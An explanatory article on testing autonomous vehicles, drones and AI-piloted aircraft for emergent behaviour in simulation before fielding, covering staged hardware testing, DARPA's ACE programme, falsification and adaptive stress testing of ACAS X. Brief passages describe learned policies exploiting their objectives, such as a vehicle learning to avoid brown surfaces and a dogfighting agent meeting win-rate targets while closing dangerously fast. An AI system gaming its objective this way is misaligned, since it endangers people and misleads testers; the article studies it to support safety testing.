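# Simulation-to-reality testing for emergent behaviour in autonomous systems before fielding

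## What counts as emergent behaviour, and why look for it in simulation?

Simulation-to-reality testing is a way of examining autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars, drones and groups of robots, before anyone relies on them. Developers run the machine's software in a computer model of its surroundings and look for behaviour that could cause trouble. They then check some of what they found on real machines, on a test track or range. Fielding, which means putting the system into military or civilian operational use, comes only after these checks. The system under test is the software, machine or group of machines being tested.

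Much of this work checks written requirements, such as that a car stops at a red light or a drone stays inside its boundary. Testing for emergent behaviour is harder. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody specified for any of its parts. For example, a traffic jam can form even though each driver only follows the car ahead and no car contains an instruction to form a jam. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025), which covers software for simulating very large populations, lists traffic jams alongside flocks of birds and the distribution of wealth. All three are group patterns that arise from rules followed by individuals.

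Writers on the subject disagree about whether emergent behaviour has to be surprising. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military testers, reserves the term in its glossary for coherent patterns that are hard or impossible to predict from the components. *Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of software engineering for groups of independent systems, allows that engineers may be able to deduce an emergent behaviour even when they did not expect it. Surprise is an awkward criterion for testing, because a behaviour would stop being emergent as soon as a simulation had predicted it. A more stable criterion is the behaviour's origin. If it disappears once the parts can no longer affect one another, it is emergent, whether or not anyone predicted it.

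Even so, there is no general algorithm for telling whether emergence has happened in a simulation, according to the modeller Steven Bankes, whom *Design and Analysis* cites. A person has to recognise it or write a rule that detects it.

*Emergence*, an article by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues in a reference work for systems engineers, describes three grades of emergence proposed by the social scientist Scott Page. Simple emergence is predictable from the parts and their connections, as when wings, engines and controls together give an aircraft controlled flight. Weak emergence is expected and allowed for, but nobody can work out its extent from the parts alone. Strong emergence is not seen until someone simulates the system, tests it or, worst of all, operates it. (Philosophers often use "strong" for properties that do not follow from the parts even in principle, an idea engineers have little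 use for.) Testing before fielding aims to find Page's strong kind in simulation or test rather than in operation. Governments have begun to ask for this; the US directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Incidents in service show that testing still misses some of it.

Emergent behaviour can be useful. Flight is emergent, and so are agility and resilience, which only make sense as properties of a whole system. Engineers usually join independent systems to get a service that no member could provide alone. The tester's job is to find out which emergent behaviours a system has, and then somebody has to decide which are acceptable.

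### Four sources of emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour can arise from the components of a single machine. *Autonomics* (2019), an essay on engineering autonomous systems, gives the example of a vehicle such as a golf cart that repeats its path so precisely that it wears a track into the grass. Accurate positioning, consistent planning and soft ground together cause damage that no specification covered, even though no component has failed.

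Emergent behaviour can also arise from several machines acting together, as in a traffic jam. Designers want it in a flocking robot swarm, where each robot responds only to its neighbours and the whole group turns together.

A learned policy can produce emergent behaviour by exploiting its objective. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that turns what a machine senses into actions, and training adjusts the rule to score well on a numerical measure. This measure is a proxy for what the designers want, so training also favours any shortcut that raises the score in the environment where the machine is learning. The Department of Defense gives a hypothetical example of a ground vehicle that keeps learning in use, gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The vehicle would get stuck less often but might also refuse a usable dirt road, and the Department warns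 that testers could find the change hard to notice.

Finally, machines interact with people, some of them hostile. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in under an hour. People and trading programs deal with one another in that market, and studying the components in isolation does not explain such an event. Adversaries can also exploit a machine's behaviour deliberately. Someone who learns that a drone always swerves away from nearby objects can use that sensible reflex to herd it.

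These sources overlap in practice. For example, a fleet of delivery robots with learned policies has all of them when it operates among pedestrians.

### Why inspecting the parts does not reveal it

Suppose two warehouse robots each follow the rule "wait for anything coming through the doorway". Each passes every test it takes alone, but when they meet at a doorway, both wait indefinitely. An inspector who reads either robot's program finds a sound rule, correctly written, because the deadlock is a property of the pair.

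Timing makes this worse. *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a review of research on robot testing by Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), describes how a typical service robot runs many small programs at once, each updating at its own rate and passing messages to the others. One estimates the robot's position and another uses that estimate to avoid obstacles. If the estimate is a tenth of a second old and the robot is moving at 0.8 metres a second, the top speed in the review's example, the robot is eight centimetres from where its software places it. That gap is harmless in an open room but may cause trouble in a doorway, even though neither program contains an error. Kopetz and colleagues cite earlier work in which such variable delays played a key part in the misbehaviour of groups of systems.

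Parts also affect one another in ways that diagrams of the system don't show. Drivers on a busy motorway use indicators and horns, but they mostly watch how other cars move, so a braking car gives other drivers information whether or not its maker intended it to. Kopetz and colleagues call such an indirect flow of information a hidden channel when the sender is unaware of it and the designers have not captured it. Hidden channels matter because they can create a feedback loop, in which one machine changes the surroundings, a second responds, and that response affects the first.

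An engineer can often calculate what a spring or a valve will do. The Department of Defense notes that a learned component may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts its outputs, and concludes that testers have to examine the complete system. It also lists as an integration risk that subsystems may appear to perform well separately but turn out to be ineffective or inconsistent together.

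Studying the parts more carefully would help only to a limited extent. *EB-DEVS* (2020), which proposes a formal method for modelling emergence, reports an argument that even perfect knowledge of such systems may not bring good predictions, and that simulation is the best way to study them. Testers have to let machines interact to find out what they do together, just as weather forecasters, who understand the physics well, still have to run a model forward to predict next Tuesday's weather.

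### Why physical testing alone is too slow

Doing that with real machines takes a lot of running. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much it would take for self-driving cars.

Their benchmark is the death rate on US roads in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Take the most favourable case, in which the test fleet kills nobody. How long must the clean record be before it means anything? If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below the benchmark, the record must be long enough that a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

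(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which for very small F gives n ≈ −ln(0.05) / F

With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the lower bound. If one death occurred along the way, the same reasoning would require roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a threshold, would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years to drive. These distances are so long because deaths are rare. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, and a few million failure-free miles would be enough to draw some conclusions about their rate.

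Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, around three-fifths of the 275 million. But a company accumulates miles on that scale by operating a service, so it doesn't have them when it is deciding whether to start one.

The calculation also assumes that the car, its software and the roads stay the same throughout, but they change. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, points out that a software change can require fresh evidence. A developer that updates its software every month would issue about 150 versions during those 12.5 years. Mileage alone cannot determine how much of the old record still counts for a new version, because that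 depends on what changed.

Safety engineers have criticised the calculation on other grounds. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one contributor agrees with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that the assumption of constancy is normally wrong, but still finds the exercise useful for exposing claims that rest on far too little evidence. His stronger objection is that the calculation assumes nothing is known about a car except its mileage, when developers already have some confidence in a car before they put it on the road. He thinks the realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This seems right, and it weakens the conclusion that testers must drive hundreds of millions of miles. It also means that developers must justify their earlier confidence, much of which comes from simulation.

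Miles are also a poor measure of testing for emergent behaviour, because a million miles on a quiet motorway reveal little about a four-way junction in sleet. The Department of Defense estimates that one system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, teammates and adversaries. At a minute each, a billion trials would take one machine about 1,900 years. The most important trials are also dangerous, and running them on the road exposes other people to the failures testers are looking for.

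### What a simulator does, and the two ways it can mislead

A simulator is a program that computes, in small time steps, how the machine's body and sensors, its surroundings and the other actors change. Testers give it a scenario, which describes the surroundings, the other actors and the events the system will face, such as a cyclist pulling out from behind a van on a wet road at dusk. They can repeat the scenario exactly, change one detail, or run thousands of variants in parallel without injuring anyone.

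Testing for emergent behaviour requires closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. For example, the simulator produces sensor readings, the driving software brakes, and the simulator calculates the car's new speed and position and generates the next readings from them. Testers can instead play recorded sensor data to the software and record its outputs. This is inexpensive and uses real data, but the software's decisions don't change the recording. The car behind never reacts to the braking, so no feedback loop can form between the two vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which replayed and closed-loop tests identified different inputs as causing failures.

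Closed-loop simulation suits this purpose because it can generate group behaviour that the modeller did not specify. As *Elements of a Theory of Simulation* explains, the modeller describes the individual objects and supplies a procedure that repeatedly updates them together. Running the program then generates the behaviour of the group, which the modeller often could not have described. A simulated motorway can therefore produce a jam even though none of its code describes one, and a simulated fleet can produce a deadlock that its designers never imagined.

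How far a simulation result can be trusted depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how accurately it reproduces chosen properties of the real system or its surroundings. A simulator can have high fidelity for one test and low fidelity for another. For example, it may render a street almost photographically but get the grip of a tyre on wet leaves badly wrong. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding physical situation.

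The gap between simulation and reality can cause two kinds of error. If the simulator is easier than reality, a system can pass in simulation and fail in the field, giving testers false confidence. If the simulator is harsher than reality, or inaccurate in some other way, it can produce false alarms, which are failures that would not occur in reality. Engineers can then spend weeks trying to fix a problem that exists only in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because the system can harm people nearby after fielding. False alarms use up scarce physical test time, and a team that has investigated enough of them may start to dismiss real failures. Making a simulator harsher to guard against false confidence will generally produce more false alarms.

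The main limit of a simulator is that it can generate group behaviour nobody specified only from interactions that its model allows. *Epistemology of Modeling and Simulation* (2013) describes a model as a purposeful simplification, made for a task, and a simulation as the execution of that model. Running the simulation faster or searching for longer therefore cannot add what the modeller left out. For example, if the ground in the simulator never wears, the golf cart will leave no track in the grass, no matter how often it repeats its path.

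## How does a system pass from simulator to physical test?

Developers usually move a machine from the simulator to the test track in steps, replacing simulated parts with real ones, starting with the software and ending with the people who will use the machine. This puts the cheap and harmless tests first. It also helps engineers diagnose faults. If a truck behaves well until a real computer replaces the simulated one, they know to check that change first. The table shows the usual stages, although few projects use all of them and the names vary.

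| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | What first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Nothing; a simplified model stands in even for the software | Everything | Patterns that follow from the rules alone, such as two robots waiting for each other |
| Software-in-the-loop | The software that will run on the machine | Its computers, body, sensors and surroundings | Clashes between programs, such as one acting on another's outdated estimate |
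| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some of the electronics | The body, the surroundings and most sensor readings | Effects of processing delays, overloaded computers and lost messages |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole machine, held on a rig or driven in an empty space | The surroundings and other actors | Effects of real brakes, tyres and motors on the software's next decision |
| Small or surrogate platform | Movement through real air or over real ground, by a stand-in machine | Any features of the final machine that the stand-in imitates | Effects of wind, vibration and poor positioning signals |
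| Live, virtual and constructive exercise | One or more machines, and people at simulator controls | The other vehicles and forces | Ways that people and large groups adapt to the machine |
| Test range | Machines, sensors, ground and weather | Little, apart from dummies and staged events | Physical effects of machines on one another, and sensors responding to a real scene |
| Operational trial | Everything, including the intended users | Nothing, or only the effects of weapons | Users' habits, bystanders' reactions and wear |

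In *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024) propose a shorter sequence for small drones: component tests, simulation, simulation connected to real hardware, and field tests. They advise running every test at the lowest level first, because a failure there carries less risk.

### From a model to a moving truck

*Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Army tests a convoy in which a person drives the lead truck and driverless trucks follow at a set distance and stop for obstacles.

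Even a very simple model can reveal behaviour in a truck convoy that a test with one follower would not show. Suppose each follower reacts slightly late and therefore exaggerates the speed changes of the truck ahead by 10%. If the leader slows by 2 miles an hour, the first follower slows by 2.2 and the tenth by 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2. In a long enough convoy, the trucks at the back would keep stopping and starting.

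The 10% is an assumption in the model, so engineers need the real software to find the actual figure. In the Army's laboratory, the driving software runs on copies of the truck's computers or suitable substitutes. It receives the leader's position and simulated readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and then decides whether to move. A model of the truck carries out the command, closing the loop. When testers block all radio messages from the leader, the follower stops briefly. They can also send the same fault to one truck or to the whole convoy at once, to see whether responses that are sensible for each truck produce a bad result for the convoy.

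Tests that include real electronics cannot run faster than real time. Some vehicle software has the same limitation because it relies on a real clock. Running 10,000 ten-minute scenarios in real time would take one test bench about 69 days. A hundred copies of the software on ordinary servers could finish in 17 hours, but few teams can afford a hundred sets of vehicle electronics. Developers therefore run most large searches at the earlier stages, where the timing is least realistic. This is a drawback when looking for emergent behaviour, because much of it depends on delays.

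In December 2021 the Army put a real truck on a rig with moving belts under its wheels. A person drove a virtual lead truck around a digital copy of a three-mile test track, and the real truck followed it. Testers then placed a virtual deer in the road, and the real truck stopped. Bergin and colleagues call this hardware-in-the-loop testing, although car engineers would usually say vehicle-in-the-loop because the whole truck is on the rig. The testers had switched off the truck's own sensors and fed it simulated readings, so the run showed that the truck brakes when its software perceives a deer, but not that its lidar would detect one.

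### From stand-in machines to real users

A surrogate platform is a machine that stands in for the one that will enter service. It may be a cheap drone that testers can risk crashing, or a crewed aircraft that carries the new software while a pilot monitors it. Both expose the software to real weather, which simulators often model crudely. Agrawal and colleagues note that two popular drone simulators, Gazebo and AirSim, offer steady wind or statistical turbulence but do not calculate how buildings and terrain redirect the air. They also cite Aquila, Meta's aircraft for distributing internet access, which crashed after a gust that its autopilot could not handle.

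A surrogate also has a reality gap. A quarter-scale aircraft, for example, typically responds about twice as fast as the full-size one, so an oscillation in one may not appear in the other.

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real machines (live), simulators with people at the controls (virtual), and vehicles that a computer generates and operates (constructive) in one exercise. One real drone can fly among forty simulated ones, with its software receiving their positions in messages. Experienced pilots can also try to outwit it without putting anyone in danger. But physical effects do not pass between the real and simulated participants. A simulated aircraft leaves no turbulence and does not appear on the real drone's camera.

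On a test range, real machines interact for the first time, in surroundings that the testers control. In the operational trial that follows, the intended users operate the machines and may change how the whole system behaves. For example, if follower trucks stop for every blowing branch, the drivers of lead trucks may learn to slow down near trees, a change in the convoy's behaviour that no earlier stage could have shown.

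### Choosing what to run physically

Physical tests cost far more than simulated ones. Bergin and colleagues report an estimate that, for an earlier Army system, about two and a half hours of virtual testing would have found what took eight to ten weeks to find on the track, at a fiftieth of the cost. The estimate is retrospective and comes from people who built the virtual tests, and they say live testing is still necessary. Even if it overstates the savings, a team with thousands of simulated results will be able to repeat only a few dozen of them physically.

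Researchers have written less about real-world testing than about simulation. Of the 59 papers on test environments in the review by Chur and colleagues, 43 concern simulation and 13 concern real-world testing.

Testers should repeat some of the worst simulated failures in physical tests, if they can do so safely, because the results help to separate real problems from false alarms. When hundreds of failures share a cause, one or two physical runs can represent them all. But repeating only failures will never reveal cases where the system passes in simulation and fails in reality, so the team also needs to repeat some of the passes, preferably ones that were close to failing or that depend on something the simulator models poorly.

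Lidar in snow would be a good choice for a physical test of the Army's trucks. The game engine behind the Army's simulator models airborne particles poorly, so simulated lidar tends to work better in bad weather than real lidar does. A truck could pass a test in simulated snow for that reason alone.

Testers also need to repeat a few of the physical runs, because no two are identical and without repeats it is hard to tell a reality gap from ordinary variation. Teams usually start with the least dangerous scenarios and work up, which limits the harm if the simulator is wrong.

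### What physical tests send back

The Department of Defense recommends that testers divide a mission and a system into parts, test them iteratively, and keep adding to the evidence as the system changes. In practice, this means each physical run should also improve the next round of simulation.

Suppose a follower truck brakes unexpectedly on a hill. Engineers use its logs to recreate the hill, load and speed in the simulator, then run the same software. If the simulated truck also brakes, they can look for the cause in the simulator and save the case as a regression scenario, a test that every later version of the software must pass. If it doesn't brake, the simulator is missing something, and the engineers have to adjust or extend it until the braking appears. They also have to check that the changed simulator still matches earlier runs.

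The Army compares its lidar model with the manufacturer's specifications, then with laboratory results, and finally with a real sensor in clear air, rain, fog, snow and dust. The model may no longer match the sensor after the manufacturer updates the sensor's internal software, so engineers may have to adjust it again.

Some teams now complete the cycle quickly. In a recent US project called Have Remy, student test pilots and Lockheed Martin tested an AI agent for evading missiles on the X-62A, a modified F-16. An agent here is software, usually with a learned policy, that flies the aircraft. The Aviationist (2026) reports the company's claims that the agent flew more than 100 test points, that engineers reproduced its flight behaviour in simulation, and that they sent updates to the aircraft within hours. The company has published no measurements of how closely flight and simulation agreed.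 The Aviationist found it unclear whether the project repeated the cycle or went through its stages only once.

### Air Combat Evolution

The X-62A became known through Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. ACE used dogfights, in which pilots fight within sight of each other, as a hard test for AI agents.

Eight teams entered agents in a simulated contest in August 2020. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The programme manager said that it won "in this limited environment". *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes a detailed simulation with a model of how an F-16 flies. The early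 simulations still had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so agents could learn manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. The team therefore added the missing limits before live flight.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agents then went through software-in-the-loop simulation, followed by hardware-in-the-loop simulation and constructive modelling. DARPA had also planned a stage with small aircraft, and Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* lists live subscale aircraft among the laboratory's contributions. But DARPA says in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the programme skipped that stage because the X-62A was available, which saved a year or more. The X-62A is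 itself a surrogate that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, including drones. It also carries safety pilots who can disconnect the agent.

Between 1 and 16 December 2022, ACE shared 12 flights with another programme, which was working on combat at longer range, by the Air Force Research Laboratory's count. The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were simulated, so an agent could make a serious mistake without hitting another aircraft. Engineers could switch from one programme's software to the other's in minutes.

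*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that ACE involved 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights tested a series of different versions. *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (DefenseScoop, 2024) dates the flights to between December 2022 and September 2023. But Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights against human pilots, so it is uncertain whether the total includes those dogfights.

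In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air. The agents flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Officials have kept the results classified.

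After the first flights, DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying what they were. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that supplied agents, gives the clearest public example of a problem that simulation had not revealed. On early flights, pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, which made live engagements difficult. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved at the next test events.

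This behaviour apparently got through the earlier stages. Shield AI expected its agents to win more than 90% of the fights they began as attackers and to lose fewer than 10% of those they began as defenders. An agent can meet both targets while flying in a way that an experienced pilot would not accept, and in this case people noticed the problem only when they watched real flights.

The evidence from ACE is encouraging but thin. It comes almost entirely from the programme's sponsors and contractors, who have not published a measured comparison between simulation and flight. The agents also achieved their safety record with safety pilots on board and under strict rules, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. These protections made it reasonable to fly new software within hours of changing it, but an uncrewed aircraft in service will have no pilot on board to disconnect the agent.

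### AIR and TIAMAT

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, the X-62A flights also left out real-world sensors, uncooperative adversaries, contested environments and any mission other than air-to-air combat. A later X-62A campaign partly addressed the lack of real-world sensors. It flew 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights with targeting information from a real infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

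DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), moves from one-on-one dogfights to groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* says the agents must work with fully integrated sensors, adapt to changing conditions and learn predictive models that account for uncertainty. They will fly on crewed F-16s first and transfer to an uncrewed aircraft later. Aerospace America reports that the first autonomous flight took place in July 2026, with a test pilot handling take-off and landing. The programme has not yet reached combat between groups.

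Larger groups make emergent behaviour more likely. A one-on-one fight has one pair of aircraft that can affect each other, two against two has six pairs, and four against four has 28. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor tried to predict the outcomes of simulated two-against-two engagements between AIR agents, partly to help find new tactics.

Another DARPA programme, TIAMAT (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies), explores training in several simple simulators instead of one detailed one. Training in a highly detailed simulator can take months or even years, according to DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), and the resulting policy may still fail in unfamiliar surroundings, as when a drone moves from a dense city to a coast. Simple simulators run faster, and a policy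 that works in all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one.

This seems sensible for training, but it is riskier for testing because several simple simulators may all leave out the same thing. If none of them models the turbulence behind an aircraft, their agreement is no evidence of what happens when two drones fly close together.

### Current practice in the car industry

Carmakers have more experience with these stages than almost anyone. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test self-driving systems. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts and relied on their accounts without inspecting the companies' tests, so the study is better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

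Eight of the nine described using in-the-loop stages, but not in a fixed sequence. They choose a stage according to the evidence they need and go back to simulation when the software or scenarios change. They judge a simulator's fidelity separately for each kind of test.

One engineer explained that a neural network can behave differently after colleagues compress it to fit the car's smaller computer, where it may also respond more slowly. Developers therefore test the compressed version in simulation again. Because of these possible changes, it makes sense to treat the networks on the developer's computer and in the car as different systems until tests show otherwise.

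Failures found on the road are hard to recreate in the simulator. Interviewees described serious failures that happen only occasionally and that they cannot reproduce under the same conditions. One interviewee had trouble obtaining complete logs from vehicles abroad, partly because some countries restrict the export of data. Without a good log, engineers may be unable to turn an unexpected failure into a regression scenario, and often will be when an emergent failure depends on a brief coincidence of timing.

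Song and colleagues group the practitioners' difficulties into 13 challenges. The interviewees had partial remedies for several, such as adding road data to their scenario collections, but no generally effective way to handle irreproducible failures or decide how safe is safe enough. They also had no standard rule for when a system should move to the next stage. They use requirements and measures of how many situations they have covered, and one company releases its system in phases with mileage targets. When these measures are inconclusive, they rely on experience, and sometimes testing stops because the time or money has run out.

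## How are rare failures found when testers can say what failure is?

If testers can say exactly what would count as a failure, they can have a computer search for inputs that cause it. Engineers call this falsification. It can find emergent behaviour that nobody predicted, as long as the behaviour breaks a stated requirement. Suppose the two warehouse robots are required to reach their destinations within two minutes. A search that varies their starting times will probably bring them to the doorway together at some point, and the deadlock will show up as a missed deadline even if no tester had thought of deadlocks.

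### Turning a requirement into a number

A search needs more than a pass or a fail. Suppose a self-driving car must stay at least 2 metres from any pedestrian, and it passes 10,000 simulated runs. Ten thousand passes give no hint about where to look next. Testers therefore turn the requirement into a number that is negative when the car breaks it:

margin = distance to the pedestrian − 2 metres

The margin changes during a run, and the run's score is the lowest value it reaches. If the car comes no closer than 5 metres, the score is 3. If it comes within 2.4 metres, the score is 0.4, a narrow pass, so the search tries similar scenarios next, perhaps with the pedestrian stepping out slightly later. If that brings the car within 1.5 metres, the score is −0.5 and the run is a failure. Falsification then means minimising the score over all the scenarios the simulator can run.

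This score is known as robustness. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how to calculate it for more complicated requirements. One of their examples is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The aircraft are safe if either separation is large enough, so the margin at any moment is the larger of the two:

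margin = max(horizontal distance − 500, vertical distance − 100)

The choice of units matters. If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 190 feet apart vertically, the margin is 200. It is still 200 if the vertical separation shrinks to 101 feet, so the margin shows no progress even though the search has brought the aircraft almost to the vertical limit. Dividing each term by its own limit fixes this particular problem.

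Most of these searches treat the system as a black box, running it and observing the result without analysing its internal workings. Some combine and alter the lowest-scoring scenarios. Others build a scenario one step at a time, or fit a rough statistical model to the scores so far and test where the model predicts a low score. All of them can get stuck on a near-failure that no small change makes worse. They also tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out, so the number of distinct failures a search returns is a poor estimate of how many exist.

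The lowest score may also belong to a scenario that hardly matters. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for any driving system to avoid the crash. Testers learn more from the failures that are most likely to happen.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a way to search for the likeliest path to a failure. It works with disturbances, which are things that affect the system but that it doesn't control, such as wind, sensor noise and other people's decisions. The procedure is as follows:

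1. Testers give each disturbance a probability, using data or expert judgement.
2. A program called the adversary chooses a disturbance for the next time step.
3. The simulator moves forward one step, and the system under test responds. The adversary receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. The logarithm is negative, and more so for unlikely disturbances, so implausible choices are costly.
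4. At the end of the run, the adversary receives a bonus if the system has failed. If it hasn't, the adversary pays a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing.
5. The adversary repeats this thousands of times, favouring choices that led to high totals but continuing to try new ones.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to collect reward by trial and error. Here, it trains an adversary to make another program fail. The bonus for causing a failure must be large enough that any failure earns more than any near miss. Once the adversary has found a failure, it can increase its total reward only by finding a more likely one.

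The logarithms are there because the probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of their individual probabilities, and logarithms turn a product into a sum:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The adversary can therefore collect its reward step by step and still maximise the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a drone will crash after either a freak gust with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring or three ordinary events in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The gust earns −9.2 and the three ordinary events earn −6.9 in total, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the ordinary events, which are ten times as likely. This suits emergent failures because many come from an unlucky series of unremarkable events.

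Many simulators don't let outside software read or set their internal state. With these simulators, the adversary chooses random seeds, the numbers that determine the simulator's random draws. Repeating the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly, so testers can examine software they have only in compiled form.

### Searching an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues received such software from the US Federal Aviation Administration for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The system was still under development when they tested it. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, using the 500-foot and 100-foot limits above. Each simulated pilot obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the adversary controlled any flying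 that the instructions left to the pilots.

The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. These are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then ran 1,000 or 2,000 search iterations from each. The search is better judged against plain random sampling, which found no near collisions between two aircraft in the same computing time.

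One of the failures with three aircraft is a clear case of emergence, because it does not occur with a pair. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one of them may receive conflicting messages from the other two, and it normally stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages. They then get the same instruction, follow it, and close on one another without gaining vertical separation. Lee and colleagues learned that the developers already knew about this problem, but the adversary found it after being given only a definition of a near collision and no information about coordination.

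The researchers also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions, kept the ten best paths from each, and found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the pilots were still responding to the old ones and the aircraft crossed again. They crossed a third time as the near collision occurred. This oscillation required both the pilots' delay and the instructions.

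Some of the failures were much less convincing. In several, a pilot first flew the opposite way to the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the effect of early traffic warnings, which make pilots more careful. A failure described as "likeliest" is likeliest only according to the probabilities in the model.

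### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

A search that finds a near collision proves that one can happen in the simulator. Whoever decides whether the aircraft may fly also needs to know how often one would happen. Estimating that requires a different calculation, which is hard and can go wrong.

Suppose a single disturbance, such as the strength of a gust, determines whether a drone crashes. It follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the drone crashes when it exceeds 4.75. The probability of that is almost exactly one in a million. Testers who don't know this could draw gusts at random and count the crashes. With N runs and a failure probability P, the relative error of their estimate is about 1/√(NP). For an error of 10%:

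N ≈ 1 / (0.1² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁸

They would need about 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 crashes.

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw the gusts from a bell curve centred on 4.75 instead of 0, so about half the runs end in a crash. They then give each crash a weight, which is how likely its gust was under the original curve, p(x), divided by how likely it was under the new one, q(x):

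estimated probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the crashes

A gust of exactly 4.75 is about 79,000 times as likely under the new curve, so that crash counts as 1/79,000 of a crash. The variance of a single weighted result is about 5.4 times P², so a 10% error requires 5.4/0.1², or about 540 runs. The original curve would require nearly 200,000 times as many.

Now suppose the drone also crashes when the disturbance falls below −4.75, because an equally strong gust from the other side is just as bad. The true probability of a crash is now two in a million. But the new curve is centred 9.5 standard deviations from the second danger zone, so the chance that any of the 540 runs lands there is less than one in a million trillion. The testers will again report one in a million, half the true figure, with a calculated error of about 10%, and they will have no sign in their results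 that they missed anything.

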